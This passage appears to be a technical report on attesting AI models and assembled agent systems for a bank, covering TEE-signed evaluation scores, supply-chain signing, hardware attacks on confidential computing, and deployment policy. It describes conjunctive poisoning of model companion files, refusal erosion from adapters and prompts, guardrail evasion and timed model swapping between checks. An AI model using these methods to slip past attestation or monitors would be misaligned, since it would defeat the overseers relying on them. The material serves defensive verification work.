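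For calls to outside services, they favour notarised connections. F's agent and an independent notary jointly run the encrypted connection to the model's provider, but the notary cannot read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the conversation, and F can show the bank the relevant parts while hiding its password. In their tests this usually took less than three times as long as a direct call. The bank learns that the text came from, say, OpenAI's server and that F did not edit it. It still has to trust the notary, and to trust OpenAI about which model answered. The method authenticates a distant party in a way that no party in between can forge, but it does not provide attestation.

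F can still cheat with a fully verified agent, because F decides which results to pass on. It could run the agent five times and send the bank the most favourable credit report, with a valid proof. If the bank helps set the seed, as in *Sable*, F cannot choose among results for a single call to a model. This does not help when the agent also consults live sources, because F can run it again after prices have changed.

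## Attested properties and whether they survive composition

Even if the bank could prove which model wrote every answer, it wouldn't know whether the model was any good. Attesting a digest shows that a machine loaded a particular file. Property attestation is signed evidence that a model has a stated property, such as a score of 91% on a named fraud test or a certain training history. A supplier can already sign such a claim itself, but with property attestation the evidence comes from the machine that ran the test, so the bank doesn't have to take the supplier's word for the score.

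### How a machine signs a test score

The test runs inside a trusted execution environment:

1. The machine starts the evaluation software, and the hardware measures it.
2. The software loads the model and the test questions and hashes both.
3. It runs the test and computes the score.
4. It puts the digests and the score into a report, which the hardware signs.

With the toy rule used earlier, H(x, y) = x² + 3y mod 101, suppose the model has digest 12, the test questions have digest 50 and the score is 91. The software computes H(12, 50) = 92 and then H(92, 91) = 51, and the hardware signs 51 together with the measurement of the software. If the supplier advertises a score of 95, the bank computes H(92, 95) = 63 and rejects the claim because 63 does not match the signed 51.

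The supplier never has to show the bank its weights, and the test questions can stay secret too. If the questions are secret, someone the bank trusts has to confirm that digest 50 belongs to a sensible fraud test and not to ten easy questions.

The bank should also examine how the software marks the answers, because another language model often does the marking. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that when one such judge was given 12 differently worded sets of instructions, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses it marked as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The signed report therefore has to cover the judge and its instructions, and the bank should decide which ones it accepts before it sees any scores. Otherwise a supplier could run the test 12 ways and publish the best result with a genuine signature.

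### Laminator, Attestable Audits and PAL\*M

The efficient hardware approach began with *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), which is built on Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Each property has its own short Python script, which measures it and produces a signed entry for the model card. There are scripts for the make-up of a dataset, the training of a model, its test score and a single answer. Each new property needs a new script, which someone must certify. For facts that no computation can establish, such as where a dataset came from, Laminator accepts certificates from outside organisations.

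*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) deals with a supplier and an auditor who don't trust each other. The supplier wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Both parties send encrypted files to a protected machine, which runs the audit and publishes the signed result in a public log. Later, a second protected machine checks that the model's digest matches the audited one before serving the model to users, and it attaches the audit result to the evidence for each answer. Before the audit, the supplier can also have a protected machine quantize the model and attest the conversion.

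PAL\*M, a prototype from Chantasantitam and colleagues, extends Laminator's approach to large language models. The training data for these models often doesn't fit in protected memory, so the software reads records from an untrusted disk in random order. PAL\*M hashes each record as it arrives and multiplies the digests modulo a fixed number. For example, digests 3, 5 and 7 give 3 × 5 × 7 mod 101 = 4 in any order. Each digest also covers the record's position in the dataset, so an attacker can't swap two records unnoticed.

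| System | Hardware | Largest model tested | Cost of attesting a test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Intel SGX, no GPU | 14.7 million weights | At most 0.35% more time | The same work in protected hardware |
| Attestable Audits | AWS Nitro Enclaves, no GPU | 8 billion weights, stored in 4 bits | 2.2 times the price per token | An ordinary processor |
| PAL\*M | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | 8 billion weights | 0.1% to 13% more time | The same work in protected hardware |

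Laminator and PAL\*M appear to add little overhead partly because their baselines already include the slowdown from protected hardware. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but their prices show that this figure compares an ordinary processor with a GPU. The protected machine cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. They expect a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

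The earlier figure of under 11% for PAL\*M's common operations is slightly too low, because the detailed results go up to 11.4%. Chantasantitam and colleagues also divide the added time by the total time. Dividing by the ordinary running time instead gives about 13% for the slowest test and the slowest chat session. Attesting fine-tuning added at most about 2%.

Attesting a single answer adds a large relative overhead because the computation is short. PAL\*M took 1.8 to 3 times as long as the baseline, mostly because it hashed all the weights again. In Laminator's tests, the overhead was about 40% to almost 4,000%. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and then signing each answer in software. They report the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table imply 17% to 117%, so they seem to have put percentage signs on fractions.

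Chantasantitam and colleagues checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, an automated prover, against an attacker who controls the host machine and the network. The prover confirmed that such an attacker cannot forge or replay a report, or change the inputs or outputs, without detection. The proof treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit, so it does not cover an attacker who connects a different GPU.

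A newer paper from an overlapping team, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), points out another gap. Existing systems measure the software at start-up and hash the inputs and outputs, but don't observe what happens in between. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the machine-learning library could replace the weights after the software has hashed them, or send a request to a smaller model on the same machine. The paper's remedy checks almost every write to memory and every jump to an address chosen at run time, and marks the evidence if anything outside the requested operation has interfered. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. The team did not test a language model.

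### From the base model to the system

Suppose the bank has attested evidence that B's quantized model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a good test. The following argument is tempting:

1. The model with digest 12 refuses 95% of the harmful requests in the test.
2. The bank's assistant contains the model with digest 12, unaltered.
3. Therefore the assistant refuses 95% of those requests.

The conclusion can be false even if the evidence for both premises is genuine. It follows only if nothing else in the assistant affects refusals. Nobody has attested that, and it is implausible, since people add adapters and prompts to change what a model does.

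An adapter is a separate file, so the base model's digest does not change when the bank loads one. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary medical, legal or coding text can weaken a model's refusals even if the data contain nothing harmful. Other researchers have found the same effect in several families of open models and with LoRA adapters. C could therefore train its analyst adapter in good faith on fraud cases and produce an assistant that complies with requests the base model refused. The public models examined in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) include some whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals.

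The argument would still fail even with an attestation of C's training. Chantasantitam and colleagues propose chaining attestations to obtain guarantees over a model's whole life. A chain could show that C trained the adapter on the model with digest 12 and that this model once scored 95%. The bank would then know the adapted model's history but would still have no score for it.

Changing the prompt has a similar effect and doesn't involve any new weights. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, put the same requests to 13 models under different system prompts. They separated a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, d′, from its general reluctance to refuse, c:

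d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The average c was 0.302 when prompts told the model to prioritise refusing and 0.553 when they told it to prioritise answering. c was higher with the answering prompts in all 13 models, while d′ changed much less.

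For a model with d′ fixed at 2.4, the formulas convert those two averages into refusal rates. The model would refuse about 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones under the refusing prompts, and 74% and 4% under the answering prompts. An attested score of 82% would therefore be wrong for a system that used answering prompts, even if every byte of the model matched. There is less evidence for the three newest commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because Gupta and Tanwisuth gave each of them only 28 to 30 requests.

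The added parts can also improve a model. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), one model complied with 59.3% of harmful requests phrased as logical appeals, and a carefully written system prompt reduced this to 46.2%. The bank can't know whether its assistant is better or worse than the base model until somebody tests it.

PAL\*M's report on a test covers the model, the tokenizer, the test questions and the score, but has no separate entry for a system prompt. If the evaluation software adds a system prompt, the bank has to find it in that software and compare it with the bank's own.

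### Properties that follow from the parts

Some properties carry over from the parts to the whole system. If each part has a valid signature from an approved signer, the system can be described as made of signed parts, because that claim is only about the individual parts. To confirm it, the bank also needs a complete list of the parts, such as the signed description behind a system identity. A score does not carry over this way because the parts produce it jointly.

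| Property of the assistant | Does it follow from evidence about the parts? | What the bank also needs |
|---|---|---|
| An approved signer has signed every part | Yes | A complete list of parts |
| No part comes from a barred source | Yes | A complete list, and the lineage of each derived model |
| Nobody trained any part on a certain dataset | Yes | Training records for every model and adapter, and for the models they came from |
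| The agents cannot send customer records outside the bank | Sometimes | Each part's permissions, the connections, and rules for what the parts can do together |
| It identifies 90% of fraud cases in a test | No | A test of the assembled system |
| It refuses harmful requests | No | A test of the assembled system |

Suppose an analyst agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside, while a coordinator agent can send email but cannot read the records. Each agent passes a check that it cannot leak the records on its own, but together they can leak them, because the analyst can give the records to the coordinator to email.

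Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof that such cases exist. Let u₁ be the ability to read the records, u₂ the ability to send email, and f the forbidden ability to leak the records, which needs both. Write cl for everything that can be reached from a set of abilities. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. In public benchmarks of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% of the recorded tasks had a step that needed two or more abilities at once. Such steps are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

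The proof shows that checking parts one at a time isn't enough, but the same framework offers a partial remedy. Software can quickly compute everything the assembled system can reach if it has a complete list of the rules for combining abilities. The bank could write such rules for permissions and connections and find this leak without a trial run, but nobody can write a similar list for what a language model will say.

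### Files that do harm only together

An attacker can exploit the same structure. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that uses two text files distributed with a model. One is the script that prepares prompts and formats answers, and the other is a settings file. Each file looks harmless when inspected separately, but when both are present, the script changes the answer after the model has written it. The model's weights stay the same, so any attestation of those weights remains correct.

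Arif and colleagues tried this on 15 models with harmless changes, such as an added banner. On the five models they examined most closely, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence, and in 75% to 82% when the signature covered the weights but not the two text files. They mention output formatting and filtering as reasons for variation in these figures. It is not clear why partial signing helped at all, since nothing checked the altered files.

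They say that signing the full release, including both text files, blocks the attack "by construction". This follows from how signatures work and agrees with the earlier rule that a manifest should list every file the loading program reads. But signing protects only against someone who changes the files after an honest publisher has signed them. The attacker they describe is a developer who re-uploads a familiar model with altered companion files. That developer could sign the whole package, so the bank still has to check who signed it.

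Signing the full release also assumes a single release from one publisher. In the bank's assistant, the settings might come from B and the formatting script from the bank's own staff. Each could sign every file it publishes without anyone signing the combination.

### Testing and signing the assembled system

No supplier can sign for the whole assistant. A has never seen C's adapters, C has never seen the bank's prompts, and D may not know which model calls its tools. The integrator, who puts the system together, is the first party to have all the parts. Here that is the bank or a contractor it hires. Seth and colleagues similarly argue that the developer who fine-tunes a model is usually best placed to measure the damage.

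Because that argument fails, the integrator should test the assembled system and sign the result. The signed statement should contain the system identity, the evaluation software with its marking instructions, the digest of the test questions, and the score. If only the bank relies on the score, an ordinary signature from its testing team is enough. Hardware evidence becomes useful when a regulator or a customer has to rely on the score without trusting the bank. The production system could then compare its identity with the tested one before it starts, as Attestable Audits does for a single model. Duddu and colleagues suggest extending Laminator to combinations of several models but did not build this.

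The integrator has to test the version it will deploy. Schnabl and colleagues let a supplier audit a quantized copy and deploy the full model, treating the audit as a valid approximation. In their experiment, the quantized model got 51.4% of multiple-choice questions right and the full-precision model 58.9%. Three runs of the quantized model on different machines ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%, so chance probably explains only part of the gap. The full model also ran with a different context size, which may have contributed. The audit understated the full model's accuracy, but an audit of another property could err in the other direction.

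Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that conclusions about fine-tuning can change depending on which safety test and which judge are used. Fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety questions with incoherent text, which automated judges marked unreliably. The bank should therefore measure whether the assistant still does its job as well as whether it refuses, since an assistant that produces nonsense may appear safe.

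The main objection to testing the whole system is the cost of repeating the test. Every change to a part creates a new system identity, and the old score no longer applies. On PAL\*M's hardware, an attested multiple-choice test took 8 to 14 minutes and a translation test took two to four hours, depending on the model. If the assistant has six parts that each change once a month, the bank needs 72 tests a year. At four hours each, that is at most 288 hours of GPU time, which a bank can afford. But if the bank allows any of 20 adapters with any of 10 prompts, there are 200 combinations, and one round of testing takes up to 800 hours. Expert review of the answers would cost far more than the GPU time. Retesting also delays changes, and a security fix for D's tool server shouldn't have to wait for a long test of fraud reports.

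The bank could run a short test after a small change and the full test after a new model, adapter or prompt. This is sensible, but someone has to judge that the small change cannot affect the rest of the system, and the original argument failed because of the same kind of assumption. Also running the full test on a fixed schedule would limit how long a mistake could last.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and argues that safety belongs only to the whole arrangement of technology, people and organisation in its context of use. By that standard, even a test of the complete assistant misses factors such as whether staff read the cases the assistant flags. The bank therefore has good reason not to sign "this system is safe", but it can still truthfully sign a narrower claim, such as a refusal rate on a stated test with a stated configuration.

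Another way to reduce retesting is to put a fixed check around the parts that change. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run an agent inside a protected machine with a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's messages. The evidence shows that a particular open-source guardrail ran when the agent produced the answer, while keeping the agent private. The agent's developer can change the model or prompt without invalidating that claim, as long as the measured software gives the agent no way to bypass the guardrail. In their tests on Amazon's cloud, running the agent and guardrail this way took 25% to 38% longer.

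Such a guarantee survives changes to the parts because it concerns a step that every answer must pass through, but it is weaker than a guarantee of good behaviour. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their evidence as proof of safety. The content guardrail they tested caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and a dishonest developer can study its public code and learn to evade it. For the bank, a guardrail could reduce the harm from a bad update between full tests, but the bank would first have to measure how many of its own assistant's errors the guardrail catches.

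## Compromised keys, broken hardware and stale evidence

Every check the bank makes ends at a root of trust, which is a key or hardware component that a verifier must accept without further proof. The bank's software traces a file's certificate to an authority on its list, or a hardware report to Intel's key. The bank's assistant depends on at least seven roots of trust, not counting the keys of A, C and D.

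| Root of trust | What the bank would wrongly accept if it failed |
|---|---|
| B's private key or login | Any files that a thief signs as B |
| B's identity provider | Files from a stranger whom the provider confirmed as B |
| Sigstore's certificate authority | The same, even if B and the identity provider made no mistake |
| Sigstore's log | A signature made after its certificate expired, or one that B cannot find |
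| The attestation key of one processor | A report of any measurement, from any computer |
| The chip maker's own signing key | Reports from processors that do not exist |
| Intel's or NVIDIA's verification service | A pass for a machine that should have failed |

A failure at one root doesn't always affect the running system. If the bank tested B's quantized model and wrote its digest, 12, into the production policy, a thief who later steals B's key can sign another file, but the production system will refuse it because the file's digest won't be 12. The theft endangers the next release the bank adopts. Saved digests can't replace signatures, though. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that a saved digest shows that the bytes haven't changed since the customer saved it, but doesn't show that they were the right bytes to begin with.

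The owner of an important root can divide control of it among several people. Five keyholders signed Sigstore's root of trust in 2021. If a scheme requires three of five keys, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that three or more are stolen is about 10 × 0.01³, or 0.001%. This estimate would not hold if all five keyholders' devices shared a flaw, because the thefts would no longer be independent.

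### Valid signatures on malicious software

Attackers who can get the legitimate system to sign for them don't have to break the cryptography. In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases of Ultralytics, a popular AI library, on PyPI. The project used trusted publishing, in which an automated build workflow logs in under its own identity, without a long-lived password. The first malicious releases came out of that workflow with valid attestations. According to Nesbitt, the attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those releases had no attestations.

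The transparency log made the investigation much easier, although it did not stop the attack. PyPI (2024) reports that the log and the attestations showed the first packages had come through the project's existing workflow and not from a stolen token, which narrowed the search. A customer who required attestations would have rejected the second batch but still installed the first.

Attackers have since done the same on a larger scale. On 11 May 2026 they compromised 42 JavaScript packages from the TanStack project, and the malicious code spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral. They had stolen the build workflow's login token and used it to sign through Sigstore. Several reports said the packages carried attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA (2026) objects that the build platform lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires. The objection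 is fair, but it would not have helped a customer, because SLSA also concedes that these attestations were indistinguishable from genuine ones. The customer has to judge the build platform separately.

Three weeks later, an attacker used a maintainer's compromised account to publish more than 30 infected packages under a Red Hat name. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker put a fake release workflow on short-lived side branches. The main branch was untouched, and the packages had valid provenance. Because this provenance records the source repository, commit and workflow, a customer could have refused any release that didn't come from the main branch. The bank's policy should therefore specify which workflow and branch may sign for a supplier, as well as the supplier's name.

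In-toto, the framework behind the statements in OpenSSF's signing format, allows a stricter rule. The project's owner signs a layout in advance, listing the build steps, the keys authorized for each step and what may pass from one to the next. A layout can also require two independent builders to produce matching output, so an intruder would have to compromise both. B could use this for quantization, since GGUF conversion is repeatable once the recipe and environment are fixed.

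### Physical attacks on server memory

Attestation keys can be stolen too. Intel first built SGX for desktop processors, with memory encryption that could detect tampering and the replay of old data. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server versions dropped these protections as makers raised the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. On servers, the same data written to the same address also produces the same encrypted text each time, which leaks information to anyone who can watch the memory.

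In 2025 researchers exploited these weaknesses with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and its slot. Another attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. All four attacks require brief physical access to the machine, and the attacker generally also controls its system software.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected | Guarantee that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
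| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Secrecy of SGX memory; AMD's attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Intel's SGX attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Intel's attestation; secrecy of keys inside AMD machines |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Secrecy and attestation on TDX; integrity of memory on AMD |

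Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham developed the Battering RAM device, and KU Leuven gives its price. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM broke AMD's attestation even on fully patched systems. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* says that the equipment for WireTap is available second-hand. An earlier estimate put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000.

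TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues took an Intel system with fully up-to-date status and extracted the key that certifies its reports. Anyone with such a key can use any computer to sign whatever report they like. In the toy exchange, an attacker could put the reference value 61, the bank's nonce and the attacker's public key in a report, and the bank would encrypt its customers' transactions so that the attacker could read them. The researchers also ran a language model's chat interface without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a genuine report from another computer's GPU.

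The stolen key can come from a machine outside E's data centre. A bank that accepts a report from any genuine Intel machine relies on the physical security of every such machine, including one that somebody bought second-hand and opened at home.

DDRop makes selected writes to memory disappear, so the processor keeps treating old data as current. The attack doesn't require stealing a key. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used it to replace the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, and the genuine processor then signed the false value. In the toy example, E could start a machine with an altered kernel, whose measurement is 49, and obtain a valid report that gives 61. The researchers also switched another customer's machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original data, and the machine's attestation status did not change. According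 to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

Other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their reports, with a 100% success rate. *Mior* (2026) achieved similar results by a different method. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's Milan processors that extracted the secret seed used to derive the chip's attestation keys. A software update can fix the vulnerability, but it can't replace a seed that attackers have already copied.

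### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside their threat models. Intel (2025) said it had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025), which covers the newer memory. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and it gives the same answer to a separate report in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

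A practical reason for this is that fixing the repeating encryption requires changing the encryption engine inside the processor, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not deliver such a fix as an update. It did suggest a stronger integrity mode, available on its newer server processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode would have stopped De Meulemeester and colleagues from reading another customer's memory, but not from forging the launch measurement of their own machine.

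A vendor can still choose to fix an attack that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD released fixes for it in December 2025. The document lists a "platform info bit" beside each fix, which presumably lets a verifier see from a machine's report whether the fix is in place.

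Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these products are supposed to withstand physical access. Whether he is right depends on whom the customer suspects. If the bank worries about other customers of E, or about an intruder who has remotely taken over E's management software, the chip makers' reply is adequate, because such attackers cannot attach a circuit board. The software attacks on AMD are a more serious problem for that bank.

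A rogue technician is a harder case. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a network on this hardware. Those are real obstacles, but an insider may not need long. The essay puts the time needed for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes, and a passage that Schneier quotes puts it at three.

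If the bank suspects E itself, the reply is not enough, because E employs the guards. A government could also secretly compel E to cooperate. According to the essay, the US issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and bar the recipient from telling the customer. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, who thinks it was never realistic to remove the host from the circle of trust and that the technology is meant to make compelled disclosure too expensive. Parts for DDRop cost $159, so the expense now lies mainly in getting someone to the machine unnoticed.

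Several projects try to prove where a machine is. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let E sign a statement that it controls the processor named in a report. According to the essay, Google's evidence for TDX machines lacked such a statement, so a report from a machine in a basement could look exactly like one from Google. Microsoft's Azure provided one, but with a layer of software that outsiders could not match to its published source code. Intel had not released the tools for its scheme when the essay appeared.

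An endorsement of this kind would stop a stranger from using a stolen key to pose as E. It can't show that E itself is honest, because E signs it. Customers who need protection from the operator could send the same request to two unrelated clouds and compare the answers, allowing for rounding differences. One honest cloud is enough to expose a substituted model. But this check also exposes the customer's data to a second cloud. For data that E must never see, the bank should use its own machines.

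### Withdrawn models, old releases and later changes

Evidence can also be genuine but out of date. Suppose B discovers that the source of its quantized model was poisoned and withdraws the file. Copies on other sites still carry B's valid signature. Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't solve this, because the log's timestamp keeps old signatures valid. B has to publish a separate notice of withdrawal, and the bank has to check for it.

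In a rollback attack, someone supplies an older release with a known flaw. In a freeze attack, the customer simply stops hearing about new releases. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software repositories, addresses both by dividing the signing among four kinds of key:

- Root keys, stored offline, state which other keys are valid.
- A targets key signs the list of files and their digests.
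- A snapshot key signs a numbered statement of which lists are current.
- A timestamp key, the only one that has to be online, signs a short-lived statement that the snapshot is still the latest.

If the bank last saw snapshot 14, its software refuses snapshot 13. If an attacker keeps supplying snapshot 14 after B has moved on, the timestamp soon expires and the software raises an alarm. An attacker who steals the online key can prolong the freeze by signing new timestamps, but cannot add a malicious file. A new installation of the bank's software has no earlier snapshot number to compare with, so it relies more on expiry.

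The bank needs a similar rule for whole systems. In the earlier example, a new version of D's tool server changed the assistant's identity from 24 to 96. Suppose the new version fixed a security flaw. E could still restart the old assistant and answer the bank's nonce with a genuine report for 24. The nonce would show that the report was new, although the software was old. The bank therefore has to remove 24 from its reference values when it approves 96, and make sure every verifier receives the change.

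A system can also change after a component has measured it. If an intruder replaces the weights in memory, as described earlier, the next report will contain the same measurements as the previous one.

| Method | What it handles best | How long a bad part stays in use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | A known bad model or stolen key | Until somebody notices, plus the wait for the next download of the list | An attacker may block the list |
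| Expiry | Blocked updates and forgotten approvals | Up to the remaining lifetime | Honest parts stop working if nobody renews them |
| Repeated attestation | Different software loaded after start-up | Until the next check | It misses changes that nothing measures |

Revocation works best when it happens before the thief uses the stolen credential. In September 2025 attackers altered the build workflows of many projects to steal their PyPI access tokens. PyPI (2025) cancelled the affected tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them there. A stolen attestation key is harder to revoke, because the chip maker first has to learn which processor it came from, and the machine in the TEE.fail experiment appeared normal. Intel's ownership scheme would at least make recovery possible, because a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and invalidates endorsements of the old one.

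How quickly a problem is discovered usually matters more than how quickly the news is distributed. If B takes three weeks to find the poisoned source, it makes little difference whether the bank downloads the revocation list every hour or every day. Expiry limits the damage even if no one discovers the problem. But a 30-day lifetime can leave a bad model in use for 30 days, and a one-hour lifetime stops the assistant if the renewal service is down for an afternoon.

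Suppose the bank requests an attestation once an hour, at a random moment, and E switches to a cheaper model for ten minutes of that hour. If the report shows only the model loaded at that moment, the bank has a one in six chance of catching the switch. If E does this in 20 different hours, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (5/6)²⁰, or about 97%. E can avoid detection entirely if it can predict when the checks will happen.

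The append-only register described earlier is much better for this purpose. If the approved loader adds the digest of every model it loads, the register will show the cheaper model until the machine restarts. A restart also erases the private key in protected memory, so the bank's encrypted connection fails and its software has to attest the machine again. The bank should therefore require a loader that records each load, and check the register at every new connection and at unpredictable times in between.

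### How long a signature scheme lasts

Signature schemes can also become less secure over time. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents guided by human experts had found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. The RSA keys in normal use today are twice as long, so these weaknesses are no reason to distrust a recent signature. The December joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to act on because it doesn't name the affected schemes.

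Once a signature scheme breaks, an attacker can forge a signature with any date. A verifier can still tell a genuine old signature from a new forgery if the genuine one was logged before the break and somebody kept a copy of the log's root from that time. The log's tree depends on a hash function, which may stay secure after the signature scheme breaks. B therefore has good reason to log its signatures now. Moving to a new scheme later will take B little work if SHA-256 is still secure, because B will only have to sign the small manifest again.

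NIST published its main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, in 2024. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, but the difference is trivial for a 100 GB model. The harder part is that every link in the chain has to change. If B signs with ML-DSA but its certificate authority still uses a broken scheme, an attacker can forge a certificate for B without breaking ML-DSA. Processors will probably take longest to change, because their attestation keys come with the hardware and servers stay in use for years. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is adding post-quantum cryptography as it moves from SGX to TDX.

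## Turning evidence into a deployment decision

Verification can show the bank that C signed an adapter or that a machine started an approved kernel. The bank then uses a policy to decide whether to send that machine its customers' transactions. A policy is a written set of conditions that software applies to the verified facts in the same way every time. Two organisations with different policies can obtain the same facts about a model and decide differently. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster of servers that rejected a correctly signed model because of its licence. Another operator might have accepted the licence and run the model.

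A policy should cover both the files and the machine, according to Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026). An approved machine can load a poisoned model, and a genuine model can run on a compromised machine.

### A policy for the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank has approved D's new tool server, which changed the assistant's system identity from 24 to 96. It has also moved to a patched kernel, with digest 23 instead of 20. With the toy rule, H(x, y) = x² + 3y mod 101, the boot register now goes to 21, then 5, then 70, where it used to end at 61. The bank's policy could have five conditions:

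1. **Signers.** B has signed the quantized model, C both adapters, the bank's release team the prompts, and D the tool server.
2. **Lineage.** B's signed statement traces the quantized model to A's weights, and the bank or an independent rebuilder has reproduced the conversion.
3. **Measurements.** The boot register is 70 and the system identity is 96. Debugging is off, and the evidence binds the GPU to the virtual machine.
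4. **Age.** The evidence contains the bank's nonce and is less than five minutes old.
5. **Missing information.** If the software cannot check a condition, it treats that condition as failed.

The bank's software applies the policy to three machines. The first runs the approved system. On the second, somebody has replaced the analyst's adapter with an unsigned file whose digest is 44. The third runs the right model, adapters and tools on last month's kernel.

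| Condition | All parts approved | Unsigned adapter | Outdated kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Lineage of the quantized model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Boot register | 70, pass | 70, pass | 61, fail |
| System identity | 96, pass | 53, fail | 96, pass |
| Age of evidence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Decision | Send transactions | Send nothing | Send nothing |

The unsigned adapter may be an attack, or C may have forgotten to sign a genuine update. The software cannot distinguish the two, so it refuses the machine and the bank asks C. Running the base model without the adapter would not solve the problem, because nobody has tested that system either. An engineer cannot get the file through by signing it, because the policy accepts only C's signature on adapters.

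The third machine's report is genuine and seconds old, so the bank catches the flawed kernel only because it removed 61 from its accepted values. If E needs a week to update all its machines, the bank may have to accept both 61 and 70 during that week, which would let an attacker use the old kernel.

An assistant whose model passes the policy still needs limits on its actions. Microsoft recommends putting a separate program between the model and its tools. That program permits only listed actions, limits how often they can happen and releases passwords only for approved actions. Irreversible actions need independent approval. The bank could apply these controls to email so that an approved model that reads a malicious document still cannot send customer records to a stranger.

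### Where reference values come from

Somebody has to establish that the approved software produces 70. The simplest way is to start it on a test machine and record the result. Calimero Network's *Policy Management* describes an automated version that starts a temporary copy of the project's key-management service, requests a hardware report, extracts the measurements, writes them to a file of candidates for the release policy, and then destroys the copy. This method gives the correct values for whatever the developers installed, so if an intruder had already altered the build, the altered version would become the approved one. An independent rebuild from the source code would expose the difference.

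Customers of a hosted service usually depend on the vendor's reference values. Kerner reports that Cohere registers what it calls "golden values" with Intel's attestation service, and that Intel confirms that a machine matches them when it boots. If a vendor keeps its list of values private, the customer learns only that the machine matched something the vendor approved. The vendor could approve a special build for one customer, and that customer's check would still pass. If the vendor publishes the list, customers can notice a new value, but they can't tell from the value alone what changed.

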